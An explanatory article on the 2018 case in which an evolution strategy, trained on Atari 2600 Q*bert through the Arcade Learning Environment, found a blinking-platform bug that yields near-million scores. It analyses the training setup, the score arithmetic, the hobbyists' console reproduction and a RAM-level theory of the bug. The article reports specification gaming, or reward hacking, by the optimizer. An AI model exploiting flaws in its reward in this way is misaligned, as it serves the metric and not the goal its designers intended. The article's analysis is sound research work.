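# Game Score Bugs and Emulator Flaws Found by Optimizers in Atari Games

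## Atari games, emulators and the score as a target

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. Since the early 2010s, machine learning researchers have used its games to test programs that learn to play by themselves. Such a program receives the screen image, moves a simulated joystick, and is judged by how many points it scores. Any procedure that searches for higher-scoring behaviour is an optimizer, and its target is the score even when that differs from what the game's designers intended.

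In 2018 two optimizers earned points in ways their makers had not foreseen. In February, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) described a program that reached a state in Q*bert where the platforms blink and the score rises rapidly. In July another team presented a program that used a reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge. Either oddity could come from the original game or from the emulator, the software that researchers run in place of the console. The Montezuma's Revenge team first blamed the emulator for the key, then five months later called it a feature of the game. Judging such claims requires knowing the rules of both games and something about the software that connects a game to a learning program.

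### The two games

Arcade History's _Q*bert [Model PB5360]_ describes the rules of the Atari 2600 version, which Parker Brothers published in 1983. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes (the "platforms" of the 2018 paper) and changes their colour by landing on them. Each cube is worth 25 points. Once every cube has the destination colour, the round ends, the player receives a 3,100-point bonus and a new pyramid appears. The home version's pyramid has 21 cubes in six rows, one row fewer than in the arcade game. A round without extras therefore earns 525 points for the cubes and almost six times as much for finishing.

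Red balls roll down the pyramid and squash Q*bert. A purple ball rolls to the bottom and hatches into Coily, a snake that chases him. The best defence against Coily is to jump onto a flying disc just before the snake catches up, which sends it over the edge and earns 500 points. Another creature, Sam, does no direct harm but turns cubes back to their original colours, and catching him earns 300 points. The player starts with four lives. The game has five levels of four rounds each, and level five repeats until the lives run out. The blinking platforms appear at the end of the first round, when the game would normally move on to the second.

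Montezuma's Revenge, from the same publisher a year later, is a game of exploration. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through a maze of rooms full of deadly creatures and picks up keys. A key disappears after opening one door, so the choice of door matters and a key that comes back is valuable. A level ends in a treasure room, where Joe collects jewels until he drops through the floor; Atarimania's *Montezuma's Revenge* records a trick for staying there. The game is known for being hard to learn. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, still described it as a labyrinth that no general algorithm had solved.

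### From the cartridge to the training code

An Atari 2600 game is a tiny program stored in the cartridge's read-only memory (ROM). The word ROM has also come to mean the program itself, copied to a file so that other machines can run it. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper on the research software of that name, a ROM is typically 2 to 4 kilobytes. The console has 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), where the game keeps track of positions, lives and points during play. The joystick has three positions on each axis and a single button, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible inputs.

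Researchers usually run the ROM in an emulator rather than connect a learning program to a real console. An emulator is software that imitates the console's hardware on an ordinary computer. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) wraps an open-source emulator called Stella. It sends joystick moves to the emulator, returns screen images or the contents of RAM, reads the score and detects when a game has ended. It can also store a copy of the emulated console's memory, known as a save state, and resume play from there. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gives many learning tasks the same set of commands. Gym's Atari games run on ALE, according to the Farama Foundation's *FAQ*.

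The outermost layer is the researchers' training code, and its settings shape what an agent can do. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let their program choose an action every fourth frame and held that action in between, which makes 15 decisions a second at the console's 60 frames a second. They shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the program the last four pictures together, so that it had information about movement. They also ended every game after 25,000 steps, which is about 28 minutes of play if a step means one decision.

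A cap on playing time has a large effect on scores. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in some easy games the agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit yields six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Similarly, if an agent has found an endless source of points, its final total depends largely on when the researchers stop the game. Research groups also differed on many other settings. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had already documented how diverse evaluation methods had become in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

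Randomness is another such setting. Without added randomness, ALE is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same start always lead to the same state. The Farama Foundation warns in its ALE documentation that a program could therefore memorize one good sequence of moves and ignore the screen. A no-op start makes this harder by opening each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30 in the Q*bert experiments. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game by repeating the previous action with a fixed probability, usually 0.25, whatever the agent has just chosen. An exploit that needs exact timing might still work after the idle steps but fail under sticky actions.

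Determinism does help people investigate strange events. With sticky actions switched off, they can replay an event frame for frame in the same emulator if they have a record of the starting state and the inputs.

### How ALE turns memory into reward

ALE reads the score from the few bytes of RAM where each game stores it, not from the picture. The source code is public, for instance in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a package that Rust Digger's *ale-sys* (2020) dates to February 2020, two years after the Q*bert runs. The code's getDecimalScore function splits a byte into two four-bit halves and treats each half as a decimal digit, so three bytes hold six digits. If the three bytes contain 01, 27 and 75, the function returns 12,775.

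ALE typically calculates the reward as the difference in score between one frame and the next, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment*. If the hero turns a cube and the score goes from 12,775 to 12,800, the agent receives a reward of 25. The details vary by game, and ALE has a separate file for each, such as QBert.cpp and MontezumaRevenge.cpp, both listed at Docs.rs. ALE also uses these files to determine whether the game is over.

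The agent cannot distinguish points earned by finishing a pyramid from points caused by a programming error, because both are changes in the same bytes. The function that reads those bytes can also misread the score. It does not check that each half-byte holds a digit from 0 to 9, so if both halves of the lowest byte held 15, it would add 165 to the score. The score has only six digits, so a counter that rolls over from 999,999 to zero can produce a huge negative reward.

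### Two kinds of optimizer

An evolution strategy (ES) improves a neural network by random variation and selection. The network takes in the screen and outputs a joystick move, which depends on many adjustable weights. The procedure makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and has every copy play a game. It then ranks the copies by score and starts the next round from a weighted average of the best ones. In the version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used, scores affect the average only through this ranking, and the procedure doesn't use which moves earned the points or when. A single copy that happens on a large number of points goes to the top of the ranking and counts most in the next average, although the other good copies dilute its effect.

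In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent receives its reward step by step during play, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. DQN, the DeepMind program that popularized this approach on Atari games in 2015, learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Both kinds of method usually discount future rewards, so later rewards count for less.

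Many RL programs also use reward clipping, which limits every reward during training to between −1 and +1 so that the same settings work for games with very different scales of points. But clipping also stops the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. In Q*bert, a cube for 25 points and a dead Coily for 500 both count as 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and their agents went after big ones, sometimes neglecting the main objective. In Space Invaders, their best agent never missed the mother-ship, which crosses the top of the screen from time to time.

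### Game bug, emulator flaw, interface fault or rule

When an agent collects points in a strange way, the cause can be in any of these layers. A game bug is an error in the ROM itself, so it also occurs on a real console. An emulator flaw is behaviour that occurs in the emulator but not on a real console running the same ROM. An interface fault is an error in the research software that reads the score or decides when a game ends. There may also be no error, only a rule that the programmer wrote and the researchers did not expect.

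| Explanation | Real console, same ROM | Second emulator, same ROM | Where to look in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game bug | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour occurs | An error in the ROM's instructions |
| Emulator flaw | Behaviour does not occur | Usually does not occur | Stella's imitation of the hardware |
| Interface fault | Game and displayed score are normal | Game and displayed score are normal | ALE's file for the game, or its score functions |
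| Unexpected rule | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour occurs | ROM instructions that serve this purpose |

A real console provides the most telling test, because behaviour that occurs there does not depend on Stella or ALE. Failure to reproduce the behaviour shows much less, since the trigger may require a rare position or a movement within a fraction of a second, which a person with a joystick can easily miss. A second emulator is more convenient but provides weaker evidence, because two emulators may share old code or the same misunderstanding of the hardware. A current release of Stella is a natural candidate. It will differ in places from the old copy inside ALE, which has a file at Docs.rs with a revision date of July 2007, but both derive from the same earlier code.

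Neither test can distinguish a game bug from an unexpected rule, because bugs and rules both come from the ROM and occur wherever it runs correctly. To tell them apart, somebody has to find the responsible instructions in the ROM's machine code, or find the behaviour described in the manual or by the programmer. Even the code may not be enough, because it determines what the game does, while what the programmer wanted is sometimes a matter of interpretation.

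Interface faults are easier to catch. If the score the game draws on the screen matches the sum of the rewards from ALE, ALE is reading the score correctly. If they differ, the source files are the place to look. According to the ALE documentation at Rust Digger, files ending in .hxx or .cxx belong to Stella, and those ending in .hpp or .cpp belong to ALE.

When news of the Q*bert exploit reached the AtariAge forum, in a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, one player guessed that the trick might require pressing up and down, or left and right, at the same time. We can rule this out without an experiment, because neither a normal joystick nor ALE allows it. Each of ALE's 18 inputs contains only one position per axis.

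When a research paper attributes a fault to the emulator, the error may instead be in the game. Toromanoff and colleagues found that BattleZone consistently reached a point in ALE where the game hung, after which more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. They attributed this to "a bug in the emulator". They may well be right, but an error in the cartridge would look the same in ALE, and telling the two apart would require testing the game on a console or reading the ROM.

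## How an evolution strategy found the blinking platforms in Q*bert, February 2018

Chrabaszcz and two colleagues at the University of Freiburg came across the Q*bert exploit while comparing two evolution strategies. In 2017, Tim Salimans and his colleagues at OpenAI had used a specialized type, called a natural evolution strategy, to train networks to play Atari games, a task that deep reinforcement learning had dominated until then. The Freiburg team wanted to know whether the good results depended on that type, so they compared it with a very basic "canonical" evolution strategy from the 1970s.

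The two algorithms differ in how they use the scores of the noisy copies. Salimans and colleagues estimate a gradient, which is the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ, and suppose that the copies scatter around the current weights θₜ in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

gradient of E[F(θ)] = E[F(θ) · (θ − θₜ) / σ²]

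where E is the average over all possible copies. In practice this means multiplying each copy's noise by its score and averaging the results, so that noise from high-scoring copies counts most. OpenAI's version replaces the scores with ranks scaled between 0 and 1. It also tries every noise vector with a plus and a minus sign, which makes the estimate steadier, and it feeds the estimate into a modern update rule such as Adam. REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient method, computes its gradient in the same way, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues therefore regard OpenAI's ES as equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm. The canonical ES has no gradient estimate, no paired noise and no Adam.

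### The canonical ES line by line

The team's procedure, Algorithm 2 in the paper, uses θₜ for all the network's weights in round t, σ for the size of the noise, λ for the number of noisy copies (the offspring) and μ for the number of copies that contribute to the next round (the parents).

- Lines 1 and 2 are loops. The procedure runs round after round, and within each round it repeats lines 3 and 4 for every copy from 1 to λ.
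- Line 3 draws a noise vector εᵢ, with one random number from a standard normal distribution for each weight in the network.
- Line 4 adds σεᵢ to θₜ, plays one game with the resulting network and records the score.
- Line 5 sorts the noise vectors by score, with the best first.
- Line 6 moves the centre of the search: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_μ ε_μ).
- Line 7 optionally adjusts σ. The team tried a standard method for this, found that σ barely changed in the time available, and in effect used a fixed value.

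The weights w in line 6 depend only on a copy's place in the sorted list:

wᵢ = [ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i] / Σⱼ [ln(μ + 0.5) − ln j], with j running from 1 to μ

For the main comparison, the team used 798 offspring and 50 parents. For the best copy, the numerator is ln 50.5, or 3.92, and the denominator is 47.62, which gives a weight of 8.2%. The second-best copy gets 6.8%, the tenth 3.4%, the fiftieth 0.02%, and the other 748 get zero.

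Suppose one copy reaches the blinking platforms and scores 980,000, while the other 49 parents score 16,675 each. The winner's weight is 8.2%, and it would be the same if the winner had scored 16,700. If the algorithm instead weighted parents in proportion to their scores, the winner's weight would be 55%.

A single lucky game therefore changes the network only a little. Random vectors with this many entries are almost perpendicular, so the noise of the other 49 parents hardly adds to the winner's noise or cancels it. The new centre contains about 8% of the change that made the winner different, which is probably too little to repeat the winner's game. The network usually learns an exploit only if copies that benefit from similar changes repeatedly finish near the top.

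The number of parents determines how strong this dilution is. With 10 parents the winner would get 28% of the weight, and with 400 parents only 1.5%. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried six values between 10 and 400, found that the best value differed from game to game, and then used 50 for all games.

### The training runs

The network was nearly the same as in DQN, with about 1.7 million weights. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours, work that would take a single processor five and a half months. One processor tested the current centre of the search, and the other 399 played two games each per round, for a total of 798. The authors call this the "5 hours" setting, because 800 processors could have done the same work in half the time. They also saved the network after two hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and labelled it "1 hour".

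They ran each algorithm three times on each of eight Atari games. OpenAI had not released its Atari code, so the team wrote its own version of OpenAI's ES with advice from Salimans.

Long episodes and undiscounted scoring made it easier for the search to find and keep an endless source of points in Q*bert. Episodes could last up to 25,000 steps. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, gives the limit as 100,000 frames. Each step was therefore one decision covering four frames, and a full episode lasted just under 28 minutes. The ES ranked copies by their undiscounted total, so points from the last minute counted as much as points from the first.

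The limit also stayed fixed throughout training, whereas Salimans and colleagues had adjusted theirs during training. In the conference version of July 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that this is the main reason their version of OpenAI's ES gave different results from the original. A fixed long limit steers the search from the beginning towards networks that do well in long games. In Q*bert, OpenAI had reported a score of 147.5 after one hour, while the three Freiburg runs of the same algorithm reached 1,250, 1,400 and 8,275.

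Episodes continued after the agent lost a life, so a network could learn strategies spanning several lives. The unclipped rewards mattered because the exploit begins only after the agent finishes the first pyramid. The bonus for finishing counted as much as 124 cubes, rather than one as it would have with clipping, so a copy that finished would normally rise far up the ranking.

A game contained little randomness apart from the random idle steps at the start, because the network always chose the action with the highest output.

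### The blinking platforms

The team watched recordings of its trained networks and found two odd strategies in Q*bert. In one, the agent repeatedly lures Coily off the pyramid. The other is the blinking-platform exploit.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported in February 2018 that the agent completes the first level and then starts to jump from platform to platform, apparently at random. "For a reason unknown to us", they wrote, the game does not move on to the second round. Instead, the platforms blink and the agent quickly collects points, reaching close to a million by the end of the episode. They called this an in-game bug but gave no evidence that the error was in the game and not in the emulator.

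The conference version describes the trigger a little differently. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent "finds a sequence of actions that completes the first level", and they add in a caption that it solves the level "in a specific sequence". This suggests that the trigger is how the agent finishes the pyramid, and that the aimless jumping afterwards may only be how a network behaves on a screen it has rarely seen. The authors still did not know the reason, but they now called the bug "previously unknown" and reported that it had since been reproduced on an original console.

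### Eight good games out of thirty

After training, the team played 30 test games with the final network of each run. These networks were the centres of the search, without added noise, so the scores reflect what the search had settled on rather than a lucky result from one noisy copy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all six five-hour runs on Q*bert.

| Run, ordered by mean score | OpenAI's ES (Freiburg version) | Canonical ES |
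|---|---|---|
| Best | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 |
| Worst | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |

Only one of the six runs shows the exploit. No canonical ES network had scored above 8,000 after one hour, so that run began using the exploit between the one-hour and five-hour marks.

A standard deviation of zero means that all 30 test games ended with the same score, so the idle steps evidently made no difference to those networks. Perhaps nothing important happens in Q*bert during the first two seconds, the longest that 30 idle steps can last. But the start mattered a great deal for the network with the exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report in the preprint that 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score, although the network's weights were the same in every game.

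That remark explains why the standard deviation in the figure of 263,242 ± 433,050 is much larger than the mean. The 30 games total about 7.9 million points. If 22 of them contributed only a few thousand points each, the other eight must have averaged almost a million.

The standard deviation allows a more precise estimate. Suppose for simplicity that all eight high games ended with the same score H and all 22 low games with the same score L. The two published numbers then give two equations:

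(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) · √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The solution is H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. The real games must have varied somewhat, and L is sensitive to this. If the high games' scores had a standard deviation of 100,000, the low games would average about 4,000 and the high ones 976,000, still just below a million.

The equations assume that the authors computed the standard deviation by dividing by 30 rather than 29, which is also common. The run with 16,673.3 ± 6.2 confirms this. Q*bert scores are multiples of 25, and only 28 games at 16,675 and two at 16,650 produce those figures. Their standard deviation is 6.2 when dividing by 30 and 6.3 when dividing by 29.

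The table alone also supports a count of eight high games. With nine, the low games would need a negative average. With seven, they would average over 24,000, which was hardly low for Q*bert at the time, since Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around that score. So the run in the table is almost certainly the one described in the text.

The low-scoring games averaged an estimated 2,100 points, while finishing the first pyramid brings at least 3,625 (525 for the cubes and 3,100 for the bonus). This suggests that in many of these games the agent lost all its lives before finishing the pyramid, and so never reached the point where the exploit begins. Training did little to prevent this because each copy played only one game per round, so a copy that was strong in every game could rank the same as one that had a lucky start.

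Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that both algorithms often found solutions that broke down under different starting conditions, and not only in Q*bert. In Breakout, their best canonical ES run averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, because the network sometimes dug a hole through the wall and shot the ball behind it, and sometimes lost quickly.

The exploit did little for the canonical ES in the team's main comparison. The team compared each pair of runs with a Mann-Whitney U test, which, like the canonical ES, uses only the order of the scores. OpenAI's ES scored 12,775 in every test game of its best run. If all 22 low-scoring games of the canonical ES were below that, the test favours OpenAI's ES for this pair (p ≈ 0.001), even though the canonical ES has a mean twenty times higher. Over all eight games, the canonical ES was significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs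 and significantly worse in 7, and the other 8 showed no significant difference. The team concluded that the old algorithm was competitive.

### What kept the score below a million

The preprint reports that the agent gained "close to 1 million for our episode time limit", which implies that a longer episode would have brought more points. A total of 981,000 in 28 minutes is about 590 points a second, the equivalent of changing 24 cubes every second. The agent made only 15 decisions a second, so ordinary cube changes cannot explain the total.

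Lehman and colleagues write that the game's counter "maxes out at 99,999" and that the exploit makes it roll over many times before the frame limit ends the game. At 590 points a second, a five-digit counter would return to zero roughly every 170 seconds, or nine times in a game worth 981,000 points.

Whether those points would reach the agent depends on ALE. If ALE subtracts the previous score from the current one, a rollover cancels everything earned since the counter was last at zero. For example, if the counter stands at 99,975 and the agent earns 50 points, the counter rolls over to 25 and the agent receives a reward of −99,950 instead of +50. The rewards in a game would then add up to the last reading minus the first. With a five-digit counter, no game could end with a total above 99,999, but eight test games ended near 980,000.

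So either the counter has six digits or ALE corrects for the rollover. The shared score code in the copy at Docs.rs contains no correction. Its getDecimalScore function has versions for two, four and six digits, but none stores the previous score, so none can detect a rollover. A correction would have to be in QBert.cpp, the file that also determines which version Q*bert uses. The test scores rule out the four-digit version with plain subtraction, because 12,775 is larger than 9,999.

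| Highest counter value | What ALE does at a rollover | Highest possible total | Consistent with about 980,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,999 | Plain subtraction | 99,999 | No |
| 99,999 | Adds back 100,000 | Depends on playing time | Yes, with nine rollovers |
| 999,999 | Plain subtraction | 999,999 | Yes |
| 999,999 | Adds back 1,000,000 | Depends on playing time | Yes, with no rollover |

A six-digit counter with plain subtraction seems the most likely. It matches the six-digit version of the function and needs no special code, and ALE's programmers had little reason to write a correction for scores that no learning program had come near. If so, Lehman and colleagues may have left out a 9. But two of the people who ran the experiment co-wrote the anecdote and may well have watched the counter roll over. Their description would be right if QBert.cpp contains a correction.

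If the rewards were corrected for the score counter rolling over, "nearly a million" is what the agent could earn in 28 minutes. If they were calculated by plain subtraction from a six-digit counter, no total could exceed 999,999, and the eight high games came within about 2% of that. The time limit may still have been what stopped them, but it would be quite a coincidence for it to do so just short of the maximum. A longer episode might even have lowered the reported score, because a game that earned 1,002,000 points would appear in the results as 2,000.

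Some of the 22 low games could in principle be of this kind, although the authors say the network failed to exploit the bug in them. Rollovers could also have affected the training, because a copy whose counter had just passed a million would drop to the bottom of the ranking. The search would then favour networks whose games ended shortly before that point.

Lehman and colleagues report that the record rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The higher figure also comes from the network's good games, but it averaged 263,242 over all 30 test games.

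Two checks could settle most of this. The first is to watch a recording of a complete high-scoring game, in which a five-digit counter would return to zero nine times. The second is to run the same network with the limit cut to 50,000 frames. At a steady scoring rate, the good games should end near 490,000 points if the counter never rolled over unnoticed. If the original totals left out one rollover of a six-digit counter, the agent had earned about 1,981,000 points and should earn about 990,000 in half the time.

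## Testing whether the Q*bert bug lay in the cartridge or the emulator, 2018 to 2020

In early 2018, the AI researcher Miles Brundage shared the preprint's passage about the blinking platforms on Twitter, and Tom Simonite of Wired brought Warren Davis, who had designed and programmed the 1982 arcade original, into the conversation, according to _A video game-playing AI beat Q*bert_ (2018), an article from The Verge. Davis replied that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but that he didn't think the arcade version would do the same.

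He could not confirm much more than that, because the Atari 2600 cartridge contains a different program for a different machine. Knight's _AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug_ reported that he couldn't really say much about any port. The BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ reported that he was not familiar with the ported code. Neither article quotes anyone who worked on the 2600 version.

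Davis's remark is therefore weak evidence that nobody designed the blinking state, and it is not evidence of whether the fault lay in the cartridge or in Stella. He programmed the arcade game, so he would not be expected to know of an error in someone else's program. Some writers gave his remark more weight. According to Silicon UK's _‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive_, Davis "confirmed" that the agent seemed to have found something unintended. Lehman and colleagues found it surprising that even the game's original developers were unaware of the bug, though they acknowledged that those developers had made a different version.

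Press reports also confused readers about what the agent had been playing. The BBC called it "an updated version of the game", and Knight called it a PC port. An anonymous commenter under Slashdot's _AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs_ (2018) concluded that the bug existed only in a bad port. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used ALE, which runs the 2600 ROM in Stella. It was still unclear whether Stella had carried out the cartridge's instructions correctly, which a test on an old console could check.

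### Why players suspected the emulator

Several people who knew the Q*bert cartridge well thought the bug was not in it. On 28 February 2018, in an AtariAge thread that LS650 (2018) started, a user called Atariboy asked whether faulty emulation wasn't the more likely explanation. The recording looked too contrived to him. The agent throws away three Q*berts in quick succession by jumping off the bottom row, finishes the pyramid with its last one, and then triggers something that, as far as he knew, no player had ever seen. He had also seen Battlezone continue after his last life, with an invulnerable tank and a working score counter, on an AtGames Flashback, a modern console with built-in Atari games.

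On Slashdot the next day, Tempest_2084 made the same guess. He said he had only watched the video, but that he and most other fans had played the 2600 version extensively and never seen anything like it. In the AtariAge thread that mckafka99 started, R.Cade tried to move after completing a level, couldn't, and wondered whether the researchers' system had an emulator bug.

None of this was strong evidence. R.Cade's failure shows only that moving the joystick after a round is not enough to trigger the bug. The contrived look of the recording is less suspicious than Atariboy thought, because an evolution strategy ranks networks only by their scores, and losing a life doesn't lower the score. The three early deaths may have shifted the timing usefully, or they may have been unrelated to the bug.

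It was still reasonable to suspect the emulator, because it was old. On 5 March the user stephena wrote in mckafka99's thread that ALE contained an old version of Stella, which he believed was "something like a 3.x version". Stella's developers could have fixed an error since then without the fix reaching ALE, and an agent that plays thousands of games in such a copy is quite likely to run into any remaining errors. A test outside ALE was needed to determine whether the emulator caused the bug.

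### The console reproduction

On 28 March 2018 a user called gsampson35 announced in the same thread that the trick had been found. Five days later he wrote that he had posted a YouTube video of himself doing it on his own console. He is evidently Glen Sampson, one of the people credited for the "glitched pyramid" entry in Atari Compendium's _Q*BERT_, a hobbyist list of the game's tricks and bugs.

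According to Sampson, the player first copies the pattern of moves from the agent's recording. When the level ends, the player pauses for a split second and then moves. At this point Q*bert can reach only the bottom two rows.

The Atari Compendium adds several conditions, one of which is that the player can climb higher only by jumping while the cube under Q*bert is blue. On a blinking pyramid, the same joystick move would therefore work at one moment and fail at the next, which may partly explain why the agent's jumps looked aimless.

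The state can end in at least three ways:

- A red Coily appears, the round ends and the next one begins normally.
- Q*bert jumps onto the remaining disc at the lower left, and normal play resumes.
- Q*bert reaches the top, where a black Coily and garbled graphics appear, and the round resets.

The red Coily appeared when hobbyists repeated the agent's exact sequence of moves. According to the Compendium, this short version of the bug differs from the lasting one by a slight pause before the first jump after the round. A person with a joystick can copy the order of the moves but not their timing to a sixtieth of a second, which probably explains why the first attempts failed.

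The Compendium reports that those attempts had the same outcome on a real cartridge and console as in the Stella emulator. Without the pause, the state collapses on both, so the timing of the moves explains the difference better than an emulator flaw does. An emulator flaw would have been a good explanation if the state had lasted in Stella but collapsed on the console.

Some of these observations have video or pictures behind them, and others rest on a written statement.

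| Observation | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking state on a real console | Sampson, in the thread by mckafka99 | Video, according to Sampson |
| Red Coily ends the state | Atari Compendium | Picture and video |
| Disc at the lower left leads back to normal play | Atari Compendium | Video |
| Black Coily and garbled graphics at the top | Atari Compendium | Picture |
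| Climbing works only from a blue cube | Atari Compendium | Written statement |
| Same outcome on console and in Stella | Atari Compendium | Written statement; the entry does not say which machine each clip shows |

If Sampson's video is genuine, it rules out both an emulator flaw and an interface fault, which leaves a bug in the game or an unexpected rule. A rule seems very unlikely, because the graphics are garbled and an accidental pause determines whether the state lasts. A programmer who wanted to hide a bonus for skilled players would presumably have made it work properly.

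This evidence is limited because it all comes from hobbyists, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test with a record of the exact inputs. But a fake would have been easy to expose, because Sampson described how to repeat the trick and anyone with the cartridge could try it. The Freiburg researchers also accepted that the bug occurs on an original console. Only fairly specific contrary evidence, such as repeated failures to reproduce the bug in careful tests on several consoles, would give reason to suspect the emulator again.

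### Had a human player seen it before?

The BBC wrote that the program had exploited a loophole "that had never previously been discovered" and that no human player was believed to have uncovered its tricks, but two AtariAge users remembered otherwise.

One of them, Mr SQL, wrote in LS650's thread on 1 March 2018 that he had seen this mode once on real hardware and wasn't sure how he had triggered it. The other, FujiSkunk, gave far more detail in mckafka99's thread a day later. He could never produce the bug reliably, but it had happened often enough to convince him that the game was at fault, not the hardware. He used to tug at the joystick while the game was awarding the end-of-level bonus, so that he could move as soon as the next level began. Sometimes Q*bert would instead jump off the bottom of the pyramid and die, and the next level would start in a very different colour. He was fairly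 sure that Coily had to be on the board when the level ended.

Neither man offered a recording, and both wrote after the agent's video had appeared, so either could easily have matched it to a vague memory of some other glitch. FujiSkunk's account deserves more weight than Mr SQL's because he described the circumstances before Sampson published his recipe, and moving the joystick just after the level ends did turn out to matter. His memory of dying off the bottom edge also fits a state in which Q*bert can at first reach only the lowest two rows. But he could have taken Coily's position and the timing from the agent's video. The odd colour is the most useful detail for a check, because a player could enter the state, jump off the pyramid and see what colour follows.

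Other experienced players had never seen the bug, but this does not contradict FujiSkunk's account. The bug is evidently hard to trigger, since even the agent's own network triggered it in only about eight of 30 test games. A player who did trigger it would often jump off the edge within seconds. FujiSkunk did not think he had ever noticed the extra points.

At least one person, then, had probably encountered the bug before 2018. The evolution strategy contributed a recording that others could copy. The players who remembered the bug gave no method for triggering it, and FujiSkunk said he didn't know one. The BBC's claim is clearly wrong about the other trick it described, luring Coily to his death, because players already knew very similar tricks.

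### A bonus timer that never reaches zero

Showing that the error is in the ROM does not explain what it is. George Phillips, who posted a link to the relevant moment in Sampson's video, hoped somebody would study the game's machine code. Another user, carlsson, had guessed that finishing the first level on the last life might corrupt a memory location. FujiSkunk doubted that the number of lives mattered.

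The most detailed explanation came two years later, on 25 July 2020, when a user called ChildOfCv revived LS650's thread with a theory that links the endless round to a known oddity in Coily's movement. According to ChildOfCv, the timer that counts down the end-of-level bonus is at RAM address $D0 (hexadecimal), immediately after a list of horizontal positions that the game uses to draw the objects that come down the pyramid. He says the list has no entry for the top row because objects always fall onto the second row and continue from there.

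The home version's pyramid has six rows, so the list should have five entries, for rows 2 to 6. If each entry takes one byte, row 2 is at $CB and row 6 at $CF. An instruction that stored a position for a nonexistent row 7 would write to $D0 and overwrite the timer.

According to ChildOfCv, Coily can reach row 7 because of how the game splits his jumps into stages. A state number controls the animation. It is normally 14 or less, and a larger number keeps Coily still. At state 7 the game chooses his next square by comparing his position with Q*bert's. If Q*bert is lower on the pyramid, the game adds one to Coily's target row, and otherwise it subtracts one. It does the same for left and right. At state 0 Coily moves to the chosen square.

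The error occurs if something interrupts the jump between these two points. When a level ends, the game sets Coily's state to 32, which makes him pause. The state then has to pass through 7 again, so the game makes a second choice before carrying out the first, and Coily moves two squares at once. Players may have seen this after catching the green ball, which also freezes him.

In the agent's recording, the level ends with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above him. Applied to that position, the theory gives this sequence:

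1. Coily is in row 5 and Q*bert is below him in row 6. At state 7 the game sets Coily's target to row 6.
2. Q*bert completes the pyramid before Coily has moved, and the game sets Coily's state to 32.
3. The state comes down to 7 again. Q*bert is still below Coily, so the game adds another one to the target, which is now row 7.
4. At state 0 Coily moves to row 7 and disappears from the screen.
5. The game keeps storing his horizontal position in the entry for row 7, which is the bonus timer. The timer never reaches zero, and the level never ends.

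ChildOfCv also tried to explain why Coily stays in row 7. The game compares screen coordinates to decide where he goes next, and it has no vertical coordinate for a row that does not exist. Players can still hear him because, in this account, the game makes the sound when it chooses his direction rather than when he moves.

The theory also fits several observations that ChildOfCv does not mention. If the game adds the bonus while the timer runs, a timer that never reaches zero would produce endless points. The agent earned roughly 590 points a second, and at that rate the ordinary 3,100-point bonus would take a little over five seconds. Timing the bonus at the end of a normal round would test this.

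The slight pause also fits this explanation, because it keeps Q*bert below Coily until the game has chosen row 7. If Q*bert jumps up level with Coily before the second choice, the game subtracts a row and Coily stays on the pyramid. If a new Coily appears on an ordinary row and replaces the hidden one, the game stops overwriting the timer and the level can end, as the Atari Compendium reports for the red Coily.

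But the theory does not explain why Q*bert can move at all while the bonus is running, or why he can climb only from a blue cube. The trigger also looks too easy. A player has to finish in the bottom row with Coily one row above and halfway through a jump, which should happen now and then to anyone who plays a lot. A player who then let go of the joystick would see the bonus run forever. Tempest_2084 and others had played for years without noticing this, so probably either the trigger has a further condition or one of the theory's steps is wrong.

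ChildOfCv called his explanation just a theory. He had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that would let him inspect the memory, and he asked other users for a saved state from a game that showed the bug. Nobody seems to have published a confirmation or a disassembly of the relevant code since.

### How to test the theory

ALE makes the test fairly simple because it exposes all 128 bytes of the console's RAM. The RAM begins at address $80 (128 in decimal), and ALE numbers the bytes from zero, so the timer at $D0 (208) should be byte 80.

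A researcher can start without the exploit by finishing a round normally, recording byte 80 in every frame, and checking that it counts down to zero just before the next round starts. If it doesn't, ChildOfCv has the wrong address or has misunderstood what the byte does.

The second step is to record the same byte in the blinking state. Somebody could reach that state by following Sampson's recipe by hand in Stella, or by running the Freiburg network if its weights survive. The recording should include every frame, since sampling only every fourth frame could miss a brief change.

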